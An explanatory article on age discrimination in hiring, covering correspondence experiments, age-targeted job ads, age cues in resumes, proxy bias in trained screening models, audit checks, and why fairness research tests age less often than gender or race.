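# Age discrimination in automated hiring and generative AI: how it arises, how it is measured and what reduces it

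## Age discrimination in hiring and how automated screening works

Age discrimination in hiring means treating job applicants worse because of how old they are or seem to be. Economists documented it long before employers bought software to sort applications. Software now does much of the sorting. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a 2025 survey of the field by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, reports an average of more than 100 candidates per job posting and cites a count of over 250 AI tools for personnel departments. A screening system is software that scores, ranks or rejects job applicants before a person decides whom to interview. Judging whether such a system treats people fairly by age requires knowing where in the hiring process it acts and how employers treated older applicants without it.

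### What ageism means

The American psychiatrist Robert Butler coined the word "ageism" in 1969, modelling it on "racism" and "sexism". His definition combined negative attitudes towards old age, discriminatory practices against older people, and institutional policies that perpetuate stereotypes about them. The World Health Organization (WHO) now defines ageism more broadly, as stereotypes (how people think), prejudice (how they feel) and discrimination (how they act) towards others or themselves on the basis of age (*Ageing*, 2025).

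That wording isn't limited to any age group, so an employer is being ageist whether they reject a capable 24-year-old as too immature or a 60-year-old as too slow. WHO's *Ageism* estimates that one in two people worldwide is ageist against older people, but notes that younger people in Europe report more perceived ageism than other age groups. However, most research on age discrimination in hiring concerns older applicants.

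The executive summary of the *Global Report on Ageism* distinguishes three kinds of ageism. Institutional ageism consists of laws, rules, norms and practices that unfairly restrict people's opportunities because of their age. Interpersonal ageism arises between individuals, and self-directed ageism is ageism that people turn on themselves. Ageism in a screening system is mostly institutional, since the system applies one procedure to every applicant regardless of what the recruiter thinks. Self-directed ageism also matters in hiring, but the employer's data can miss it, because a 57-year-old who decides that a job is meant for young people and never applies doesn't appear in that data.

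### Open, indirect and unconscious discrimination

An employer who advertises for "applicants under 35", or a program that deducts points for an early birth year, discriminates openly. Fabris and colleagues call this direct discrimination, meaning that the protected trait itself causes the difference in outcome. It can be hard to prove, because one has to hold everything else about the applicants constant. American writers more often use the term disparate treatment, which *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2024) defines as intentional discrimination against individuals based on their protected attributes. The two terms overlap but differ on intent, since a scoring formula that penalises age fits the definition of direct discrimination even if nobody meant it to discriminate.

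Indirect age discrimination uses a criterion that does not mention age but that older applicants fail far more often than younger ones. Examples are a limit of five years' experience and a preference for recent graduates. The American term is disparate impact, which means that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group. The law tests direct and indirect discrimination differently, and an employer can sometimes justify the indirect form.

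Computer scientists also use "indirect discrimination" in a narrower sense, for cases where a model infers a protected trait from other information. Mujtaba and Mahapatra give the example of inferring gender from a first name. A model can likewise infer age from a graduation year or a long work history. These are age cues, meaning anything in an application that reveals or suggests age. Because of them, deleting the date of birth does little to hide an applicant's age.

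Unconscious bias is held by the person deciding, and it can lead to either form. Fabris and colleagues note that stereotypes can operate unconsciously and affect people's lives even where everyone openly rejects them. A recruiter who sincerely disapproves of ageism may still repeatedly find that the candidate of 58 is "not quite right for the team". Software has no unconscious attitudes, but if a developer trains it on that recruiter's decisions as examples of good judgment, it learns the same pattern, even if nobody involved holds an ageist opinion they would recognise as their own.

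### The path of an application

Hiring starts with the job advertisement. Employers choose the wording, sometimes with the help of a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can read, score and write documents), and advertising platforms determine who sees the advertisement. Both steps can change the age mix of the applicants. The economists Burn, Firoozi and Ladd tested real-world ageist phrases in job advertisements and found that they lowered the average and median age of applicants, as well as the share over 40. They conclude that language that deters older workers from applying can reduce their hiring roughly as much as direct discrimination does. An employer could screen applicants even-handedly and still hire few older workers.

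When a resume arrives, a program called a parser picks out job titles, employers, dates, schools and skills and files each under a heading, so that "sales clerk, 1989–1994" becomes a role with a start year, an end year and a length. Many employers add a questionnaire, which can filter applicants by requirements such as a driving licence and prioritise them by factors such as years of experience. Chatbots can ask the same questions in conversation. Some employers also use recorded video interviews or games, and some of the games use a model to identify players who resemble desirable candidates, such as the firm's current staff. This is a questionable way to judge applicants if the current staff are young.

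The system then scores or ranks the applicants. It may reject those who score below a cutoff, or it may only sort the list. With a sorted list, a recruiter who has 300 applications and time to open 40 in practice rejects the other 260 because of their position.

A person then reviews the remaining applicants and interviews some of them. After hiring, firms record how long employees stay and how managers rate them, and developers use these records to build the next version of the screening system. Fabris and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop, in which the decisions at each stage produce data that shape later rounds of hiring. For example, length of employment is a common prediction target, so if a firm eases older employees out early, its data will make older employees look likely to leave soon.

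### Filters, trained models and prompted language models

The simplest screening software is a filter. An employer writes a rule, such as "must contain *forklift* and *night shift*", and the program keeps the resumes that match. The program doesn't learn anything, so any unfairness comes from the rule, which anyone with access to it can read.

A trained model learns from past cases instead of following a rule of that sort. Developers give it many cases, each labeled with its outcome, such as "invited to interview", "hired" or "stayed two years", and a training procedure adjusts the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The scores therefore reflect any patterns that link resumes to the labels, including unwanted ones. In the best-known case, which concerns gender, Amazon dropped a candidate-rating tool in 2017 because it gave women's resumes lower scores. Mujtaba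 and Mahapatra trace the lower scores to the small number of women in the tool's training data.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied gender bias at Jobindex, a Danish job portal whose recruiters use both kinds of software. They can search a database of more than 180,000 CVs by keyword and filter the results by criteria such as education, work experience and salary expectations. Since 2023, they have first seen a list of CVs selected by a trained model. The model computes a matching score from the text of the vacancy and the text of each CV, and the list contains the CVs with the highest scores. Its training labels were candidates' positive or negative responses to jobs that recruiters had suggested to them, rather than employers' decisions.

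Recruiters at Jobindex may ignore the recommendations. They view about 106 CVs per vacancy on average and contact about 23 people. The search results hide names, photographs, gender and date of birth, but show work experience and education. Kaya and Bogers did not test for age, so their study does not show whether hiding these details affects age discrimination.

An employer can use a general language model without supplying past cases. A recruiter, or a program acting for one, submits the resume and job description with a prompt, which is an instruction in ordinary language such as "rate this candidate from one to ten" or "pick the best five." The criteria come partly from the prompt and partly from associations the model learned from its training text, most of which had nothing to do with the employer. Employers already use these models to draft job advertisements and interview questions,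 and Fabris and colleagues expect their use to spread from screening conversations to other stages of recruitment.

How to audit a screening tool depends on its type. An auditor may find the problem in a filter just by reading it. A trained model needs to be tested on applicants whose ages are known, preferably the employer's own. Results for a language model apply only to the version and prompt tested, so a small change to either may require a new test.

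### How employers treat older applicants without software

Researchers can isolate age discrimination in hiring with a correspondence study, which sends employers fictitious applications that differ in one trait and compares the responses. Comparing the hiring rates of real older and younger applicants does not isolate discrimination, because the two groups differ in much besides age. In a correspondence study, researchers write realistic resumes, assign the trait at random, apply to actual vacancies and count the callbacks, meaning invitations to interview and other positive replies. Because age is assigned at random, a systematic gap in callbacks must come from the employers' reaction to the age cue.

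The largest such experiment on age is the one that the economists David Neumark, Ian Burn and Patrick Button published in 2019 as *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?* They sent more than 40,000 applications to over 13,000 openings in twelve American cities. The fictitious applicants were aged 29 to 31, 49 to 51 or 64 to 66, and the year in which they had finished high school gave their age away. Women applied for administrative posts, men for work as janitors and security guards, and both sexes for retail sales jobs. The clearest gaps between the youngest and the oldest group were these:

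| Applicants | Callback rate, age 29–31 | Callback rate, age 64–66 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, administrative posts | 14.4% | 7.6% | 47% |
| Women, retail sales | 28.7% | 18.4% | 36% |
| Men, retail sales | 20.9% | 14.7% | 30% |

The rate for the middle age group in administrative jobs was between the other two, at 10.3%, so the penalty had begun by about age 50. The pattern was weaker and less consistent for male janitors and security guards.

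Neumark, Burn and Button also designed the experiment to address two weaknesses of earlier ones. The first was that researchers had often given old and young applicants the same few years of experience to make them comparable. A 65-year-old with the work history of a 30-year-old looks odd, and employers might have been reacting to that. Some of the older applicants in the 2019 study therefore had careers as long as their age would suggest.

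The second weakness is statistical. Suppose an employer calls back anyone whose total quality exceeds a threshold *c*. The resume shows quality *x*, and the qualities it leaves out are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. The chance of a callback is then Φ((*x* − *c*)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Older people have had decades to add to their skills or let them lapse, so their σ is probably larger. When the resumes are modest and *x* is below *c*, a larger σ raises the chance of a callback, so an unbiased employer would call older applicants more often, and a real age penalty would look smaller than it is. When the resumes are strong and *x* is above *c*, a larger σ lowers that chance, and the penalty would look larger than it is.

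To correct for this, the researchers added extra skills to some of the resumes at random. The same added skill changes the callback rate less in a group with a larger σ, so they could estimate the two spreads and adjust for them. After the correction, the evidence of discrimination against older women held up, especially for those near retirement age, but the evidence for older men became considerably weaker. "Older applicants" is therefore too broad a category even within this one country, and an audit that pools men and women could miss the group that fares worst.

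Other experiments have found similar results. *Ageism in Hiring* (Batinovic, Howe, Sinclair and Carlsson, 2023) is a systematic review and meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate studies, of the research on age. *The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021) pools nearly all recent correspondence experiments, whatever trait they tested. *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, a later overview from Ghent University, draws on meta-analyses of this kind and reports that older applicants received on average about 34% fewer positive callbacks, compared with 29% fewer for ethnic minorities. These figures have changed little in recent decades. In a typical experiment the older applicant was around 50 and the younger around 30, and the penalty generally grew with the age gap.

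The size of the penalty for older applicants differs by region. In European experiments, they received about half as many positive responses as younger applicants. In the United States they received roughly a third fewer, even though the American applicants were older than the European ones. Mandatory retirement ages and stronger job protection may make European employers more reluctant to hire people late in their careers, but the Ghent overview treats the cause as unsettled. Older candidates with equally relevant experience fared particularly badly if they also had years of experience in an unrelated field.

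The method can show whether age causes a difference in callbacks, but it reveals much less about employers' motives. An employer may dislike older people or assume that they are inflexible or behind with technology, and in either case researchers see only that the applicant got no callback. To study motives, researchers use vignette experiments, in which recruiters rate invented resumes. The recruiters know they are taking part in a study, so they may hide what they think.

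Correspondence studies also stop at the callback, so they don't measure job offers or pay, and they miss people whom an advertisement deterred from applying. Their averages cover the vacancies the researchers chose, whereas real job seekers can avoid employers they expect to be hostile. Records of real applications, such as the 14 million from the Chinese job platform Liepin, capture that behaviour but lack random assignment. When a fictitious applicant gets no reply, researchers cannot tell whether a recruiter read the resume and put it aside or a screening system rejected it first. The callback gap is therefore a baseline for the employer's whole process, which in recent experiments may already include software.

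## How age gets into a screening system

Age can enter a screening process through the job advertisement, the resume, the model's training data, and the employer's chosen settings. These sources require different fixes, so an auditor who finds an age gap still has to work out what caused it.

### Who sees the advertisement

Advertisers on Facebook use age more than any other targeting option. In *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023), a study of Facebook advertising in general, 49.7% of the advertisements were targeted by age. Until 2019, employers could also target job advertisements this way.

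In December 2017, ProPublica and The New York Times reported that dozens of large employers were limiting job advertisements on Facebook to particular age groups. Verizon limited an advertisement for financial analysts to users aged 25 to 36, UPS limited one for package handlers to those aged 18 to 24, and State Farm's range was 19 to 35. The reporters found these ranges in Facebook's explanations of why users were seeing an advertisement, which ProPublica's readers had collected for a project on political advertising. ProPublica also bought job advertisements on Google and LinkedIn that excluded people over 40, and both companies approved them immediately. LinkedIn changed its system after the reporters contacted the company.

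UPS, State Farm and Target replied that their age-targeted advertisements were part of wider campaigns that reached people of all ages. Several companies compared the advertisements to those in magazines for teenagers or retired people. But anyone can buy those magazines, while a 58-year-old social media marketer in St. Louis had no way of knowing that HubSpot, a software company, was showing a job in his field only to people aged 27 to 40. Goldman Sachs had a better argument for an upper age limit of 64, though it would not justify a limit of 36. People aged 65 and over made up about a quarter of those who clicked on its untargeted advertisements but almost never applied for the job.

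In March 2019 Facebook settled five legal actions over discriminatory advertising. Under the settlements, employers must place job advertisements through a separate portal that offers no targeting by age or gender (American Civil Liberties Union, *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook*, 2019). That July the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, found reasonable cause to conclude that seven employers had broken the law with earlier Facebook advertisements. ProPublica reported that all seven had excluded older workers and three had also excluded women.

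The settlement also changed a tool called Lookalike Audiences. An employer uploads a list of people, such as its current staff, and Facebook finds users who resemble them. For job advertisements, Facebook introduced a version that ignores age, gender, school, zip code and several other profile fields. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested the change by uploading lists of 10,000 voters, each drawn from a single age band, and running the same advertisement to the audiences that the old and new tools produced. Lists of 18- to 24-year-olds produced audiences with an average age of about 22 under both tools. Lists of people aged 65 and over produced averages between 57 and 63. The new tool's audiences were only slightly less skewed by age, even though it ignores the age field.

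The researchers then acted as an employer looking for people similar to its current staff, using a list of Facebook employees. With the new tool, 48% of the deliveries of a general job advertisement went to men aged 25 to 34, compared with 15% when the list consisted of random Americans. Delivery could be skewed even when the audience was balanced, because Facebook also predicts which members of an audience will find an advertisement relevant. An advertisement for jobs in artificial intelligence reached almost nobody over 35, while one for supermarket jobs went mostly to people aged 35 and older. These results are for Facebook in 2019, but any employer who asks a platform to find people similar to its current staff runs the same risk.

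### What the advertisement asks for

Dutch law forbids employers to state or imply an age requirement in a job advertisement unless they have an objective justification. For *Leeftijdsdiscriminatie in vacatureteksten* ("Age discrimination in job advertisements"), Fokkens, Beukeboom and Maks (2018) searched 1.83 million advertisements, nearly all those that appeared online in Dutch in 2017, to find out how often employers break this rule.

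*Regex in a Time of Deep Learning* (Pillar, Poelmans and Larson, 2022) describes a program that searches job advertisements for text patterns known as regular expressions. One pattern matches "you are a", then up to thirty characters of any kind, then "student". It catches "you are a motivated student" but not an advertisement for someone to look after young students, where the words describe the job. The program counts requests for a "young" candidate or one "between 25 and 35" as direct discrimination, and requests for a student, a "starter" or someone with at most three years' experience as indirect discrimination. It doesn't count a minimum number of years' experience, since the job usually requires it, or the words "junior" and "senior", which nearly always describe the level of the post.

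Fokkens and colleagues ran a strict version, which accepts only unbroken phrases, and a flexible one, which allows other words in between. The flexible version flagged 63,303 advertisements. Nearly half of these (30,468) asked for a student and 12,885 for a starter. Phrasing matters a lot for limits on experience, where the strict version found 617 and the flexible one 8,152.

To check these counts, the researchers coded 2,645 advertisements by hand. Of the advertisements that the flexible version flagged, 94.5% were discriminatory (its precision), and it found 75.7% of all the discriminatory ones (its recall). Correcting for both errors gives 63,303 × 0.945 ÷ 0.757, or about 79,000 advertisements, 4.32% of the total. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers picked the test set with a looser version of the same program, which left out phrasings that nobody had thought of.

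Pillar and colleagues examined the discriminatory advertisements that the patterns missed. Some were too terse, such as a bullet point reading "Age up to 27 years". Others were too chatty, such as one in which a team mentioned its "own advancing years" and hoped for "a younger soul". The researchers then tried sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers, but these mostly failed to separate discriminatory sentences from harmless ones. They did not even separate requirements for a maximum number of years' experience from requirements for a minimum. Today's large language models may do better, but a list of patterns lets an employer see exactly why it flagged a sentence.

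Publicity has not solved the problem. When the Dutch labour inspectorate ran the same program on 2.6 million advertisements from 2018, the flexible version flagged 3.59% of them, up slightly from 3.46%. The *Vacature check*, a checklist for employers from the Dutch human rights institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), gives a range of 70,000 to 100,000 advertisements for 2019. In March 2026 the responsible minister confirmed that reports of age discrimination were rising, mainly in recruitment, but said it was hard to know whether people were suffering more discrimination or just reporting more of it (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2026).

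Such wording can affect the screening system as well as the reader. A recruiter may turn "maximum three years' experience" into a filter. A matching model like the one at Jobindex could score resumes higher if they resemble an advertisement asking for a "starter". Employers who let a chatbot draft the advertisement need to check it for the same phrases.

### What the resume gives away

Few resumes state an age, but most contain enough to estimate one. The main age cues are these:

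| Age cue | What it suggests | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year | Year of birth, after subtracting the usual age at graduation | Some people study later in life |
| Length of work history | A minimum age | Many applicants list only recent jobs |
| Names of old software | When the applicant learned the trade | Some employers still run old systems |
| Email provider | Roughly when the applicant first went online | People change providers |
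| Employment gaps, or no recent experience | Time out for care, illness or redundancy | They may reflect sex or disability more than age |
| First name | Decade of birth, where fashions in names change | Some names stay popular for generations |
| Vocabulary | The period whose job titles and phrases the applicant uses | A template or chatbot may have supplied the words |
| Photograph | Apparent age | Retouching, or an old picture |

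The evidence for these cues is uneven. A graduation year is so informative that Neumark, Burn and Button relied on it to signal age in their correspondence study. *PopResume* (2026), a set of artificial resumes, provides a rough figure for photographs. Its faces were generated to match specified ages, and a freely available program estimated those ages with an average error of 6.56 years, which is accurate enough to tell most 30-year-olds from most 60-year-olds.

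First names clearly reveal gender and can also suggest age, though less accurately. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their age and gender in September 2021, but Kaya and Bogers could still assign a gender to later users by looking up their first names in a table built from about 600,000 earlier users. A similar table of birth years could be used to estimate age. *Bias in Multimodal AI*, a 2020 paper on an artificial recruitment test, lists age among the traits that a person's use of language reveals, although its experimental resumes varied only gender and ethnicity.

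*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 4,000 variants of 100 resumes and found that languages, hobbies and volunteering can reveal an applicant's ethnicity or gender even after the name is removed. The study did not test age.

The people who buy and build hiring software recognise some of these cues. For *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*, Sheard (2025) interviewed 23 people in Australia between March 2022 and March 2023: 18 recruiters and other personnel staff, two careers coaches, an AI expert and two employees of a large AI developer. She also analysed documents from two vendors, HireVue and Sapia. Participants pointed out that a model that favours an unbroken work history, or experience within the last five to ten years, may be selecting by age, sex or disability even if it uses none of these as inputs.

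### Why deleting the age field is not enough

Suppose past recruiters in effect scored applicants as *bx* + *ga*, where *x* is years of work history and *a* is age. They added one point for each year of work history (*b* = 1) and subtracted two for each year of age (*g* = −2). Suppose also that age rises by 0.9 years on average with each extra year of work history, so that *a* = 0.9*x* + *e* plus a constant, where *e* is the part of age that work history doesn't predict.

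A developer now deletes the age field and trains a model on the same decisions. With *x* alone, the best-fitting model gives each year of work history a weight of *b* + 0.9*g*, which is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. The model deducts points for experience, even though the recruiters valued it, because experience is now its only source of information about age.

In this example the model doesn't reproduce the part of the penalty that depends on *e*. If the developer adds graduation year as an input, *e* shrinks and the model reproduces more of the penalty. Several weak cues can together predict age well, and with enough cues, deleting the age field changes almost nothing. This is the most likely explanation of what Sapiezynski and colleagues saw on Facebook, where users' behaviour made up for the missing profile fields.

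Sheard reports that the vendor HireVue removes features that are consistently associated with a protected group and retrains the model without them. That goes further than deleting a field, but one of her participants, a recruiter and software engineer, doubted that anyone could ever remove all such signals from a resume. Many of these signals also reflect things the job requires, such as experience, so removing them discards relevant information. Deleting dates of birth also makes it harder for the employer to check whether the system treats older applicants differently.

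### What the model learns from

Age cues do harm when a model has learned to count them against people, usually from its labels. Fabris and colleagues describe employability labels as measurements with errors that are larger for some groups because the raters were biased. Recruiters' judgments of "cultural fit", for example, tend to favour applicants who resemble the existing workforce. A model that reproduces those judgments perfectly will look accurate in the developer's tests, since the tests use the same labels. The crowd-rater experiment in the section on debiasing shows this transfer of bias directly.

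Sheard's interviews show how casually an employer can choose its examples of good workers. One recruiter had put "our 50 top-performing graduates" through the model to show it what success looked like. Another described testing the best performers in a call centre, building a profile of the "ideal person" from their results and interviewing only applicants who matched it. If nearly all the graduates are in their twenties, the model may treat habits typical of that age as signs of talent, even if the firm has never turned down an older applicant.

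A label can be correct and still reflect past discrimination. One of Sheard's participants imagined an employee whom a manager wrongly writes off early in their career. The employee gets fewer opportunities and, five years later, does perform worse. The same could happen to a 50-year-old worker whose employer has stopped paying for their training.

Under-representation is a separate problem that can occur even when every label is fair. Training reduces the total number of errors, so a small group has little influence on the result. Suppose 5% of the applicants in the training data are over 50. An adjustment that lowers the error rate for younger applicants by one percentage point and raises it for older ones by ten changes the overall rate by 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 10 = −0.45 points, which counts as an improvement in training.

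The data may include few older people because the advertisement never reached them, because recruiters rejected them at an earlier stage, or because the firm employs few of them. Buying a ready-made model may not fix this. Sapia and HireVue adapt general language models using interviews with their clients' applicants, so the mix of clients determines who is in the data. Sheard expects data from science and technology employers to favour young white men. She also found that vendors seldom disclose where their data come from or whom they represent, and only one of her participants raised the matter.

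Collecting more examples of older applicants helps with under-representation but not with biased labels. If the same recruiters label the new examples, the model only gets more biased decisions to copy.

### What the employer sets

A fair model can still produce unfair results if the employer configures it badly. Most of the recruiters in Sheard's study set many of the parameters themselves. LinkedIn's recruiting tool let them filter candidates by year of graduation, years of experience and seniority, all of which can stand in for age. A cap on years of experience is especially crude. A five-year cap would exclude a 28-year-old who has worked continuously since age 22.

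Employers can also write their own screening questions and decide which answers count as bad. A recruiter at a small agency thought nothing would stop someone from using these questions to exclude older candidates, though she had never tried. According to the US authorities, iTutorGroup, which sold English lessons to students in China, programmed its software to reject women over 55 and men over 60, and turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. The company later paid $365,000 to settle the case.

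The format of a test also matters. Sheard's participants said that older candidates who lack digital skills may be at a disadvantage, and may give up or never apply. The system's scores won't show how many applicants are lost this way.

Software also makes exclusion more uniform. An AI developer told Sheard that when people discriminate against a group, some of its members still get through, but once the bias is in the code, there is a risk that none will. The effect can spread beyond one firm. A careers coach described graduate employers who share the results of the same personality test, so an applicant who scores poorly has to wait a year to retake it.

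Sheard's study is good evidence that these entry points exist, but it can't show how often they prevent someone from getting a job. She recruited participants through her own contacts, LinkedIn and recommendations. Of the 18 recruiters, 13 had used such systems, and several of the risks they described were hypothetical. Most of the interviews took place before employers began using general language models. The number of people affected could still be large. *Discrimination by recruitment algorithms is a real problem* (2025), Sheard's summary for general readers, cites an index in which 62% of Australian organisations used AI moderately or extensively in recruitment in 2024.

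### Signs and checks

Some of the checks below need test resumes. The generator in *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (2025) can produce them. It learns from CVs donated by real people and generates typical ones for a given occupation, length of experience and age. An auditor can use these to see how a system treats realistic older applicants. But typical CVs of people aged 30 and 55 differ in many ways at once, so the auditor has to change one cue at a time to find out which one affects the result.

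| Entry point | Sign that it is active | Check to run |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement targeting | An age range in the campaign settings, or few older viewers in the delivery report | Compare viewers' ages with those of people qualified for the job |
| Advertisement wording | "Young", "student", "starter" or a maximum number of years' experience | Run text patterns like those of Fokkens and colleagues, then have a person read the text |
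| Age cues in the resume | Scores fall as the graduation year gets earlier | Change one cue in otherwise identical resumes and score them again |
| Cues that remain after deleting the age field | The remaining fields predict age well | Train a simple model to guess age from the system's inputs, using people whose ages are known |
| Biased labels | The examples of success are nearly all young, or the labels record "fit" | Find out who assigned the labels, and compare them with results that don't depend on a manager's opinion |
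| Too few older people in the data | Few training cases over 50 | Count cases and calculate error rates for each age band |
| Employer settings | Filters on graduation year, seniority or maximum experience | List every filter and question, and count whom each one removes, by age |
| Test format | Older applicants start the test but don't finish | Compare completion rates by age |

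## Why fairness research tests age less than gender or race

Few researchers have run the checks above for age. AI fairness researchers, who look for unequal treatment by software and try to reduce it, mostly study gender and race. Age usually comes third, and how far behind depends on which studies one counts.

### How often researchers study age

*15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024) has the broadest count, covering 1,570 computer science and law papers classified by their titles and abstracts. Only about 10% of the papers from 2023 focused on a particular demographic group, up from 2–6% in 2017–2019, and most of those concerned race or gender. The other papers discussed fairness in general. Many proposed a debiasing method and tested it on a standard dataset, and Lenders and Oloo did not classify such a paper as being about race just because the dataset had a race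 column.

Three narrower reviews allow a direct comparison. *WEIRD Audits?* (2024) covers 176 audits of online platforms such as Google Search and YouTube, 46 of which examined group traits. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* covers medical AI, and Fabris and colleagues list 20 datasets from research on fairness in hiring software.

| Review | What the percentages refer to | Gender or sex | Race or ethnicity | Age |
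|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* | Studies of medical AI | 52% | 56% | 30% |
| *WEIRD Audits?* | Platform audits that examined group traits | 83% | 37% | 37% |
| Fabris and colleagues | Hiring datasets | 80% | 35% | 25% |

The platform audits studied age as often as race, so age isn't always the least studied. But none of them studied age alone, while 12 studied gender alone.

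Five of the 20 hiring datasets (25%) include age, but they are of little use for testing how a model scores older applicants' resumes. They consist of video interviews with 810 job seekers, mock interviews with 154 students in Utrecht, invented personnel records from IBM, applications for a single web developer job, and recommendations that Chinese job boards made to fictitious profiles. Six other datasets consist of resumes or short biographies, and Fabris and colleagues list age for none of them.

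There is also little research on age bias itself. Charlene Chu, a nursing researcher in Toronto, led a series of reviews of this research. *Ageism and Artificial Intelligence* (Chu, Leslie and colleagues, 2022), the protocol for the first review, describes a search of five databases for "artificial intelligence" together with "ageism". Chu's team screened the first 200 results in each database and found none that explicitly discussed both. Broader search terms returned 7,595 records, but the finished review, *Age-related bias and artificial intelligence*, kept only 49 papers and 25 documents from outside the academic literature. These most often dealt with programs that recognise faces or estimate ages.

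In a companion review, *Strategies to Mitigate Age-Related Bias in Machine Learning*, Chu, Donato-Woodger and colleagues (2024) found eight attempts to reduce the bias, all in systems that interpret images. The group ran its academic searches in late 2021 and January 2022, before employers began using general language models, so the reviews don't cover recent hiring tools.

### What the audits of language models vary

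Newer audits still test age less than gender or race. In June 2026, Gao, Jiang and Yan published *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, which tested 14 language models with a method based on correspondence studies. They took about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies, created four pairs of applicants for each, and asked every model whether to invite each applicant to a telephone interview. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history and age, but their names signalled different races. A second comparison, with 13 of the models, used names to vary gender. The paper opens with a lawsuit against Workday, a supplier of screening software, in which older workers are among those alleging discrimination, but the experiment never varies age.

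Other large audits also focus on gender and race or ethnicity. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang, Lin and Tai, 2025), cited in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), names its two traits in its title, as do several audits cited in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025). The 18-model test by Tan, Khoo and colleagues covered ethnicity and gender. One exception, *BiasLab* (2026), asked ten models whether organisations benefit more from hiring younger or older workers. That question measures a model's stated opinion, which may differ from how it scores resumes.

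Results for race and gender are a poor guide to age because they vary even from one model to the next. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured applicants with White names by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. Every later model either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points, and the gender results reversed in the same way. Comparable results for age would require researchers to vary applicants' ages and repeat the test across models.

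### Names are easy to change

The best-supported explanation for the gap in hiring audits is that race and gender are easier to test. Researchers can change an applicant's apparent race or gender by swapping the name and leaving the rest of the application intact. Gao and colleagues took their names from lists of distinctively Black and White names that economists had already compiled for correspondence studies.

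Changing an applicant's age takes more work than changing their gender or race. A researcher can move the graduation year, as Neumark, Burn and Button did, but then has to decide what the applicant did in the extra decades, which makes it hard to separate age from experience. This is even harder for entry-level jobs. A candidate for an assistant's job with 35 years of experience may look overqualified, and a model could reject them for that reason rather than for their age.

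Names also affect which traits end up in the data. Fabris and colleagues describe a collection of nearly a million resumes from the Dutch firm DPG Recruitment. It includes a gender for each person, inferred from their first name. To protect privacy, the firm removed the names and all dates, including graduation years and job dates, but kept the gender labels.

This explanation applies only to research that uses resumes or similar texts. Race and gender were also the targets in 44 of the 57 fairness experiments surveyed in *No computation without representation* (2020), and much research of that period used tables of data on loan applicants or defendants, in which names play no part.

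### Age has no natural groups

Most fairness measures compare groups, but age is a number, so researchers have to decide where to divide it. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (2025) notes that machine-learning researchers often turn traits measured on a scale into categories for convenience. Of the 17 platform audits that covered age, only one treated it as a number. The rest used age bands, which differed from study to study.

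Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, show how much the choice of age groups can matter. They examined nine publications that used Bank Marketing, a dataset of sales calls by a Portuguese bank. Most of these publications treated age as the protected trait, and they divided it into two groups in three different ways. The most common way put people aged 25 to 59 in one group and everybody else in the other, so a 22-year-old and a 70-year-old were in the same group.

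The researchers then trained 13 models on each of the seven versions of the data that the publications had used, and ranked the models by predictive performance and by fairness. A rank correlation of 1 between two versions means that the models ranked in the same order on both, and 0 means that the orders were unrelated. The average correlation was 0.75 for performance and 0.04 for fairness, so knowing which model was fairest on one version would tell a developer almost nothing about which was fairest on another. Differences in age grouping explain only part of this, because the versions also differed in the edition of the dataset and sometimes in the protected trait.

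Age has no natural groups, which makes results on it hard to compare. It is less clear whether this deters researchers from testing age, because they simplify race just as freely. COMPAS, a dataset about a risk score used in American courts, has six racial categories. Simson and colleagues could reconstruct how 59 publications handled these categories, and 53 reduced them to two. Another plausible explanation, though still conjecture, is that age attracts less concern because everyone is young at some point and most people expect to grow old.

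### What datasets leave out

Image datasets contain very few older people. Chu and colleagues report in their 2024 review that FG-Net, a collection of photographs for research on age estimation, has seven pictures (0.7%) of people aged 61 or over. In the much larger MORPH Longitudinal dataset, 1.4% of about 402,000 images show people aged 60 or over, and only 594 images show people aged 70 or over.

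Datasets and studies also tend to put all older people in one category. In *Digital Ageism*, Chu, Nyrup and colleagues (2022) criticise age limits such as "50+" and "60+" as arbitrary. Such broad groups can hide differences in a hiring audit, such as the further fall in callbacks between about 50 and 65 that Neumark, Burn and Button found for women applying for administrative jobs.

The evidence that datasets neglect older people is good, but most of it concerns datasets of faces. In hiring, the main obstacle is how little data companies release. Fabris and colleagues point out that employers may have to record age and gender to identify applicants. European data protection law also restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health more tightly than data on age. Many employers could therefore already check their own systems for an age gap, while outside researchers have to work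 with resumes without dates.

### The law and required audits

Age has weaker legal protection than race in many places. Simson and colleagues compared eight sources of anti-discrimination law, including international human rights declarations and European and American rules on hiring and lending. All eight protect race and sex or gender, but only four name age. The law also allows some distinctions based on age, such as mandatory retirement, that it would be unlikely to allow based on race.

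Weaker legal protection may contribute to the neglect of age, but it can't be the main cause, because researchers also neglect traits that are more widely protected. Religion was missing from all 36 datasets that Simson and colleagues examined, although all eight sources protect it. They also found that none of the experiments they surveyed used disability as a protected trait, although it appears in five of the sources and age in only four.

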